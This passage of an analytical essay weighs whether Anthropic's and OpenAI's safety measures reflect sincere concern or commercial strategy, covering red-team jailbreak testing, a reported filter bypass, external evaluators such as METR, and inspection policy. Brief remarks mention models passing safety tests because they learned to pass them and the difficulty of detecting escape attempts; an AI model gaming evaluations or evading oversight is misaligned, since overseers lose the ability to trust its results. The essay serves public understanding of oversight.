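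The June launch contained a better test. On the same day as Fable, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model at the same price, with the filters on hacking removed. Anthropic sold it only to vetted organisations. A shortage of computers can't explain that difference. Fear of copying doesn't explain it well either, because Fable had a separate filter against distillation. Suppose a company worried about hacking would restrict the unfiltered version nine times in ten, and a company without that worry would do so one time in four, perhaps to charge governments more later. A reader who began with even odds should then be about 78% confident that worry about hacking influenced what Anthropic sold.

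That worry could still be selfish. If a criminal used Mythos to shut down a hospital, Anthropic would face lawsuits and a furious government. A company would have put filters on Fable whether it was worried about the patients or the lawsuits.

### Was June too soon?

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed that Anthropic released a Mythos-level model to the public less than three months after finding no existing safeguards sufficient. Critics could reasonably ask what changed. In April, Anthropic had said it hoped to release such models widely once its safeguards were strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. By June, it had paid outsiders to attack its filters for more than 1,000 hours, and none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets past the filters on every kind of request. Anthropic released the model even though the British testers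 had made progress towards one in a brief trial.

Within days the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for foreigners, and the company switched both models off for everyone. Officials had apparently learned of a way around the filters, which Stratechery says came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find too. It later restored both models.

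The June release doesn't clearly contradict the sincere account. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also far exceeded the British testers' forecasts for hacking ability (The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*). When a rival sells something nearly as dangerous, withholding a model prevents less harm and loses the company more customers. A company would therefore have become more willing to release whether it put ordinary weight on safety or none.

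The filters hurt Anthropic's business in at least one way, because customers hated them. The filters sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, including many harmless ones. Anthropic said at the launch that it would narrow them, and in September it did. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that an update reduced interventions on medical and biological questions by 85%, and that some users would see about 60% fewer on cybersecurity. One software founder told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. The filters may have become better at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones, which would help both safety and sales, or they may have let more dangerous requests through, which would please customers but put the public at greater risk. The number of interventions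 alone doesn't show which happened, but the share of dangerous test requests that the filters still caught would.

### Keeping customers' data

Anthropic's rule about keeping business customers' data for 30 days applied to both June models. Ben Thompson expected the rule to lead eventually to the company training on that data.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gave a reasonable safety argument for storing customers' requests. Some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one will work. A company that deletes each request immediately can't see the pattern. The retention rule affected only organisations with an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing, since it already stored other customers' data. By default no employee could read the stored data, and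 a log that reviewers couldn't alter recorded every exception.

If Anthropic mainly wanted to catch attackers, it should have been happy with any method that caught them without giving it the data, whereas if it mainly wanted the data, it should have resisted such a method.

In September Anthropic adopted a new system that stores the data on computers the customer controls but still lets Anthropic look for misuse, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. This counts against the theory that the safety argument was a pretext for collecting data. It doesn't refute Thompson, who had expected Anthropic to start training on the data only if the rule didn't drive many customers away.

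The rule did annoy customers. OpenAI and other rivals kept promising to store nothing, and Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, predicted on an earnings call that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue." The rule was probably a commercial mistake, which makes it an odd example of using safety talk for profit. The episode fits the mixed account quite well, since Anthropic accepted some commercial cost to watch for attackers, then worked on a less costly method when customers complained.

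In June Anthropic presented storing the data itself as a safety requirement, but three months later this turned out to be unnecessary. The alternative may simply have taken three months to build. The remaining, subtler suspicion is that nobody looked very hard for it while the first solution suited the company, which would be self-serving belief of the kind Thompson described.

### A limit that users couldn't see

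In Fable's system card, the document of test results and safety information that accompanies the model, Anthropic disclosed its hidden limit on helping people develop rival language models. Fable's other filters notified users when they intervened, but this one would work silently, for instance by altering the user's request or adjusting the model's internal workings. The company estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than one organisation in a thousand.

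If Anthropic was worried about the speed of AI progress, and not just about reckless developers, it should also have limited its own use of the model. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, made this point within days. He suggested that the laboratory with the best model should promise not to use it for frontier research and let everyone else have it, so that the frontier wouldn't move. Anthropic did not do this. By October, the complaints against the company that Mowshowitz lists included Claude leading 26% of its AI development tasks.

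The exemption fits both a company that wanted an advantage and one that thought careful developers should stay ahead. But it is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic didn't simply want AI to slow down regardless of who was ahead.

The secrecy lasted about a day after the launch. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made the limit visible, but didn't remove it. The company gave up the part that had enraged researchers and lost little by doing so. The reversal therefore shows mostly that it listens to complaints, as one would expect of any business about to sell shares. But a company set on secretly sabotaging its rivals probably wouldn't have disclosed the limit in a public document, even one of 319 pages.

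The reasons Anthropic gave after the backlash are more revealing than its apology. A spokesperson said that the company's terms of service forbid customers to build competing systems and that the limit would help America keep its lead over foreign adversaries. If Anthropic's concern is developers without safeguards, it should lift the limit for a rival with excellent ones, but not if its concern is competition. No rival seems to have tested this, though it would be easy to do.

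### Refusing the Pentagon

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic won a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, and the military began using Claude on classified networks. The terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Early in 2026 the department, which by then called itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

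Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, or he would cancel the contract and declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might harm the United States. Officials also threatened to compel Anthropic to cooperate under an emergency law. The threats seemed inconsistent, since it is hard to see how Claude could be both a danger to the military and indispensable to it. Amodei refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth applied the label.

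A critic who thought Anthropic cared only about money should probably have expected it to give in, but how strongly depends on the amounts at stake. The Information reported that Anthropic's sales had reached a rate of $19 billion a year by the end of February, so even the full $200 million contract was worth only about 1% of a year's revenue. The label was a much bigger financial risk, because defence contractors might have to stop using Claude and other companies might avoid a supplier that was fighting the government. Anthropic's finance chief later told a court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026. Anthropic had a strong incentive to give a high estimate because it was asking the judge for help, but even a tenth of that loss would have been more than the contract was worth.

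The refusal proved popular. Within days, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing. Sales had already more than doubled in the first two months of the year, mainly because programmers liked Anthropic's coding tools, so most of the growth would probably have happened anyway. The growth is therefore weak evidence that the refusal was a marketing campaign.

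The strategic account depends on what Anthropic could have expected in February. It couldn't have counted on the downloads, and it earns most of its money from businesses, which seldom choose a supplier because of its disputes with the government. It could well have expected trouble with its own staff if it gave in. Many of them had joined because of its principles, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the same limits before the deadline. Investors had just valued Anthropic at $380 billion, so keeping a few dozen leading researchers could easily be worth more than the contract.

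One strategic theory is that Anthropic refused in order to keep its engineers. This theory is reasonable and testable, because it implies that the company would drop the limits if its engineers stopped caring about them. It also implies that much of the company did care, which most cynics are reluctant to admit.

OpenAI signed an agreement with the department on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. Sam Altman said the agreement protected the same principles, then admitted it had looked opportunistic and had the wording strengthened. OpenAI also employed people who objected to surveillance, so staff pressure alone can't explain why the two companies acted differently. But the comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic would have had to abandon published limits during a public fight, while OpenAI was joining after its rival had been thrown out.

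A fair reader might judge the refusal about three times as likely if Anthropic valued the limits for their own sake as if it didn't. Someone who began 30% confident that it did would then be about 56% confident. The dispute remained expensive. In June Hegseth rejected the company's request to remove the label, and the two sides were still in court.

Anthropic refused to let a customer use a finished product in two particular ways. That is some evidence of its attitude to surveillance and killer robots, but much weaker evidence of whether it would stop building a more powerful model. The result therefore can't be assumed to hold for every other kind of safety measure.

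### Promises that became expensive

On February 24, three days before the Pentagon's deadline, Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise to pause.

The company had loosened the policy before. In May 2025, it was about to release its first model to require a stricter level of security, and that requirement would soon start costing money. Shortly before the release, the company changed the definition of that level to no longer require protecting the model from sophisticated insiders, who are among the hardest thieves to stop.

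Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, defended the 2026 revision to TIME, arguing that pausing alone wouldn't help anyone. Under the new version, the company would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes another suggestion, that Anthropic had partly lost faith in its ability to devise the necessary evaluations. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which contains nothing binding about how it uses models internally.

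In the first of the new reports to cover Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and disclosed that it had made errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think the errors mattered much for this model, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. A company that treated its safety policy purely as advertising would probably have left out that admission. Under the original policy, though, Anthropic might have promised to stop until the standard improved. Instead, under the new policy, it said it needed to speed up its safety work, and it released a stronger model within two months.

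OpenAI has loosened its rules for a similar reason. Its Preparedness Framework describes which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards they require. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

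Both companies justified the changes by pointing to their rivals. This follows from the argument for staying at the frontier, and it may be right. But Anthropic already had plenty of rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and it knew they might not stop. Either it hadn't thought through what pausing alone would mean, or it expected governments and other companies to follow and learned that they wouldn't, or it valued the reputation the promise brought before keeping it required any sacrifice. Employees, customers and legislators had been relying on the promise for more than two years when Anthropic withdrew it.

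The mixed account fits these decisions best of the three. In a single week Anthropic dropped a promise to pause and refused to drop two limits on military use. The first decision is hard to explain if the company is sincere, and the second if it is purely strategic. The mixed account explains the difference by what Anthropic stood to lose. Defying the Pentagon might have cost it billions, but with a long pause it could have lost its place at the frontier, and with it most of what investors were paying for.

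Like other explanations made after the fact, this one can fit any decision if the estimate of what a company stands to lose is flexible enough. But it does predict that the limits on military use will come under strain if the government finds a way to make them as damaging to a company as a pause would be.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other

Private messages between colleagues can show a company's motives better than public decisions, which are always made in front of an audience. People who work together need to tell each other roughly what they are trying to do, so if a company's safety talk were a pretext, somebody would eventually have to explain the real plan to the people carrying it out. A memo that lays out such a plan is therefore strong evidence against the company. Memos expressing worry about safety are weaker evidence in its favor, since a company that uses safety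 talk strategically may still employ plenty of worried people.

The largest collection of such messages comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a business. In May 2026 a California jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict did not settle whether Altman and Brockman had misled Musk.

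The emails suggest that the founders' fear of AI was real, or at least that they expressed it in private too. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, objected to giving Musk control of a for-profit company because Musk might end up with the power of a dictator. OpenAI had no customers then, and people don't normally write to each other like that about a danger they made up to impress customers.

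OpenAI had publicly promised to share its research for everyone's benefit. In January 2016, Sutskever told the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup." This is very close to what a critic of corporate virtue would hope to find. The founders knew that their public commitment to openness helped them recruit, and they expected to abandon it. But Sutskever's reason for abandoning it was also about safety, because he was afraid of helping someone unscrupulous build a dangerous system.

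Brockman's diary attracted the most attention. In 2017, while the founders were arguing over who should control OpenAI, he asked himself in the diary what would get him to $1 billion. He also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk would be wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers presented these entries as a confession. OpenAI answered that the lawyers had quoted them out of context, and that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company with him in charge.

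Both sides could be right about this. The diary entries are good evidence that Brockman thought about getting rich, which few people can have doubted, and that he had scruples about one way of doing it. They are much weaker evidence about which motive drove his decisions, because people use diaries to try out thoughts they later reject. Brockman was also only one of several founders, and none of the others had to hand over a diary as candid as his.

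Litigation also distorts the record more generally, because lawyers search millions of words for the few that help their client. If an ordinary executive writes one sentence in 10,000 that sounds terrible out of context, 200,000 sentences will include about 20 of them, which is enough for a brief. Such sentences are stronger evidence if they occur often or if the company later did what they describe. OpenAI, for example, did set up a for-profit arm in 2019.

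### The New Yorker's documents

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based partly on private papers. Alexander quotes a passage about Page Hedley, a lawyer Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on ethics. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how to avoid a catastrophic arms race, perhaps through a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Brockman couldn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept returning to the question "How do we win?"

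The presentation dates from the time and shows that people inside OpenAI were working on cooperation when hardly anyone outside was watching. The account of Brockman's question is a recollection, nearly nine years later, by someone on the losing side of the argument. If it is accurate, OpenAI had both a sincere faction and a competitive one, and its decisions depended on which prevailed. Alexander says that Brockman's side usually won.

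Farrow and Marantz also saw memos that Sutskever had compiled in 2023, when the board briefly fired Altman, and more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei had kept while at OpenAI. Sutskever accused Altman of a pattern of lying, including about safety procedures. Amodei came to think that Altman was the problem with OpenAI. Altman disputed this portrayal. If he did mislead his colleagues about safety, that is more worrying than anything in his public statements, because those colleagues would have to act on what he told them. But Sutskever wrote his memos to persuade three directors to remove Altman, and Amodei left to found OpenAI's most successful competitor, so neither was a disinterested witness.

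Almost all of these records concern OpenAI. No lawsuit has yet exposed the diaries of Anthropic's founders, and the draft announcement that leaked in March 2026 was text the company intended to publish. It would be wrong to count the absence of cynical Anthropic memos from the public record in the company's favour, or to assume that such memos exist. If staff at two companies have the same unattractive thoughts but only one company's papers become public, that company will look worse for reasons unrelated to its character.

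### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026 Anthropic published the registration document for its share sale, known as an S-1. Investors who lose money can sue over false or misleading statements in such a document, and the directors who sign it can be personally liable, so exaggerating there carries more legal risk than exaggerating in an essay or a podcast.

But shareholders are more likely to sue a company for hiding a conflict between its mission and their profits than for overstating one. Lawyers for public benefit corporations such as Anthropic routinely warn investors that the directors may make decisions that reduce profits. A company would print that warning whether or not it intended to put safety first, so the warning is almost no evidence of its intentions (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

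The financial figures are more informative because a company has less freedom in how it writes them. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Amodei could reply that the company recently contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, which Mowshowitz counts among its real sacrifices. That stock would be worth about $75 billion at the price Anthropic got for its shares. But giving it away doesn't make it easier to stop training a model, and a pause would reduce the value of the fund along with everyone else's shares.

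Anthropic's spending commitments make it harder for the company to pause. It will need enormous revenue to pay for the computers it has promised to use, and it will probably have to keep selling better models to earn that revenue. A pause would have disappointed some investors in 2023, when Anthropic first promised to pause if necessary, but now it could leave the company unable to pay its bills.

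## Can outsiders do without knowing the motive?

A company that can't pay its bills if it pauses has little room to act on its founders' motives, however good they are. Some people conclude that outsiders should stop trying to work out those motives. They argue that executives' motives don't change how dangerous AI is, and that governments can write rules that work whether executives are sincere or greedy.

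### Is the danger real whatever executives want?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answer the charge of hype in an online supplement, *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. They say that questions about executives' schemes "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave." Whether talking about danger is profitable doesn't determine whether the danger is real. They also say that they warned Altman and Musk against starting OpenAI, and that before Amodei joined OpenAI, they advised him against his push to make AI systems ever larger.

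They are right about the facts, but outsiders get some of their evidence from the companies, and motive affects how strong that evidence is. Suppose a company says that its unreleased model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and nobody else can test the model. Suppose also that if the claim were true, a candid company and one that profits from alarm would each make it 90% of the time, but if it were false, the candid company would make it 5% of the time and the other 60%. Someone who initially thought the claim 10% likely to be true should raise that to 67% if she knows the company is candid, but only to 14% if she knows it profits from alarm.

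Yudkowsky and Soares concede that whether someone profits from giving a warning is slight evidence of how far to trust them. They add that executives often play down the danger. For example, when Altman listed his concerns to Congress in 2023, he left out his 2015 warning about humanity's survival.

If outsiders can test a model themselves, they don't need to know the company's motive to judge a claim like the one about the virus. The British AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview's hacking skills, and its results would mean the same if Anthropic had announced the model purely for publicity.

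### Should governments treat every AI company as a profit-maximiser?

Some safety advocates have argued since at least 2024 that outsiders should treat AI developers as profit-maximisers whatever their founders want. Their argument doesn't require anyone to be insincere. They accept that a safety-minded company has to stay at the frontier, but point out that the computing power this takes can only be paid for by big technology companies and large investors, who need to justify the expense. If Microsoft had good reason to think a company it was funding might refuse to release a model on moral grounds, it would do better to fund a less scrupulous rival or build models itself. So even a company full of people frightened of AI has to behave like any other business, or it will lose its computing power and its place at the frontier.

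The advocates point to November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him but couldn't make its decision last, and Microsoft came close to taking over most of the company's staff and computing power. The advocates therefore expect companies to drop voluntary safety policies once those policies become expensive, and read companies' policy proposals as lobbying. They make an exception for technical safety research, because a more reliable model is also a better product.

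Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is roughly what they would have predicted. But investors seem to tolerate some expensive restraint from a company that is growing fast. Anthropic defied the Pentagon in February 2026, at a possible cost of billions, and raised $65 billion three months later. Investors might have been less patient if sales had been falling.

The argument can be useful advice to legislators without predicting every decision correctly. David Hume wrote that anyone designing a government should assume every man is a knave, though he found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics and "false in fact". A law against overcharging would protect the child in Kant's example whatever the merchant's motive. But such a law works only if legislators can say what the merchant mustn't do and inspectors can find out whether he did it.

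### What can inspectors check?

Representative Sara Jacobs says that the SAFE AI Act, which she is preparing with two colleagues, would ensure that "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise." *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Congress hasn't passed the act. Massachusetts could become the first state to require independent tests for catastrophic risk, but the provision is part of a larger bill that will lapse if the two chambers don't agree by January 5 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

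For now, most of the checking is voluntary. In early December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX each promised the White House that they would hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They set no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic had already started giving outside evaluators the employee-like access that Amodei had promised. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was getting this access. The following month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed what Anthropic had told the public in August about AI speeding up its own research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought that Anthropic's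 models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had also read the private version of the August report, which expressed less confidence than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic may have drafted the sentence carelessly, or it may have preferred the calmer wording. The correction is useful either way, so in this case inspection made it unnecessary to judge the motive.

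But the public can't inspect most of what METR saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the missing material, Anthropic declined. In the company's reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". A company would keep this information secret whether it feared speeding up the race or wanted to protect its lead.

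Inspectors also need some power. Karpf points out that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent are in the banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. METR's record so far is better than this comparison suggests, since it published an unwelcome finding and disclosed the redactions. For an earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication and didn't remove anything. Still, a company's power to veto a review can make the reviewer cautious even if the company never uses it.

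Outsiders then have to decide whether to trust the inspectors. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long warned about AI. Someone who thinks the warnings are hype will suspect these evaluators of exaggerating, while Karpf's readers will suspect them of going easy on a future employer. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) calls for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. Cotra works at METR, and the redactions show how hard it is to publish evidence that a company controls.

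### What is left to the company's judgment?

Even an honest inspector with full access needs a definite claim to check. Cotra thinks that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape control. A model may do well on a safety test because it learned in training to pass that test. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to interpret it.

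An inspector can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept customers' data secure or gave its safety team the computers it had announced. It is much harder to check whether the company looked hard enough for a problem that nobody had thought to put in the rules, or whether it should have stopped training when the results were ambiguous. California's SB 53 reflects this difficulty. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, and lets the government check what they say about those practices.

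How much checking outsiders need also depends on what they suspect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. Choosing the lowest level means assuming the company is largely honest. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

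The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people wouldn't need to trust others if they had a guarantee that those others would do what they were relied on to do. Nobody can guarantee an engineer what her employer will do with her work in three years. A hospital that builds its records system around one company's model and a government that puts the model on a classified network are in a similar position. All three have to guess what the company will do where the rules leave it free to choose.

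### How sure does a legislator need to be?

Suppose a legislator can either let a company choose when to release its new model or make it wait 90 days. Assume a sincere company would release the model only when it is safe, so the delay would just deprive people of $300 million in benefits. A strategic company would release the model too early and do $900 million more harm than good. The table shows the cost of each mistake, in millions of dollars, with and without an outside inspection.

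| Choice | Company is sincere | Company is strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it, no inspection | 0 | 900 |
| Make it wait, no inspection | 300 | 0 |
| Trust it, with inspection | 0 | 300 |
| Make it wait, with inspection | 100 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the company is sincere. Without an inspection, trusting it has an expected cost of 900(1 − p) and making it wait has an expected cost of 300p. These are equal when p is 0.75, so the legislator should trust the company only if she is more than 75% sure of it. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) give an equivalent formula from earlier research on trust,

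p = (S − B)/(G − B),

where S is the payoff from not trusting, G the payoff if trust turns out well and B the payoff if it turns out badly. Here S is 0, G is 300 and B is −900.

The inspection is assumed to catch two thirds of the harm a strategic company would do. It also lets the legislator exempt the uses of the model that inspectors have found safe, which removes two thirds of the cost of an unnecessary delay. Because both costs fall by two thirds, she still needs to be 75% sure before she trusts the company. If she thinks the chances are even, her better choice is still to make the company wait, but the inspection lowers the expected cost of that choice from $150 million to $50 million.

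If the inspection costs $20 million, it is worth buying for anyone who puts the chance that the company is sincere between 10% and about 97%. People who disagree sharply about the company's motives can therefore agree to send in inspectors.

The answer depends heavily on the size of the harm. If a strategic company's mistake would cost $90 billion, the legislator would have to be 99.7% sure of the company before trusting it without inspecting it, and nothing in the public record could make her that sure. So for the worst dangers, the advocates who would treat every company as a profit-maximiser are close to right about how to write the law.

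The table's figures for sincere companies are also too favorable, because they assume that these companies judge well. Suppose the legislator is 80% sure that a company is sincere, but thinks that even a sincere one would misjudge one release in ten, perhaps because of self-serving belief. The chance that things go well is then 72%, so she should make the company wait.

### What happens if no restraint earns credit?

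The company's conduct probably depends on what outsiders think of it, which the discussion so far has left out. *The Decision to Trust*, a book about trust in organisations, cites studies in which people underestimated how trustworthy others were, and those others became less generous as a result.

The mixed account's rule, G + wH > 0, where G is again net private gain, shows how this could happen to an AI company. Suppose a restraint would cost $45 million and prevent $100 million of harm, and the company's weight is 0.3. If customers and recruits reward the restraint with goodwill worth $20 million, the sum is −25 + 30 = 5, and the company holds back. If everyone dismisses the restraint as a stunt, the sum is −45 + 30 = −15, and the company goes ahead. A purely strategic company would go ahead in both cases, and a company with a weight of 1 would hold back in both. Blanket cynicism therefore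 makes the company with mixed motives behave worse.

Amodei describes how this kind of credit works in hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in telling this story, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would stop working if recruits believed that every company's safety measures were equally fake.

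Giving credit too easily can do the same damage. Suppose the company can earn its $20 million of goodwill by announcing a safety council that costs $1 million and prevents nothing. It will certainly do so. If its admirers then have no more goodwill to give, holding back the model earns nothing extra, the sum is again −45 + 30, and the company releases the model. Outsiders have to give more credit for the expensive restraint than for the cheap gesture, and they can do that without knowing the motive, by looking at what a measure cost and how much harm it prevented.

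Legislators who admire a company don't have to regulate it less, though a cynic might still worry that they will. An engineer can prefer to work for the more careful company while legislators write the same law for every company, with the same inspectors. Anthropic's leaked draft bill is a good reason to keep those decisions separate, since a company can deserve credit for an act of restraint and still propose a weak law.

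The six companies' promise to hire auditors will be an early test of how outsiders give credit. Hiring an auditor is cheap, and a company could choose a friendly one. Customers and recruits who want more than a gesture could praise only companies that let their auditors publish unwelcome findings and the evidence for them.
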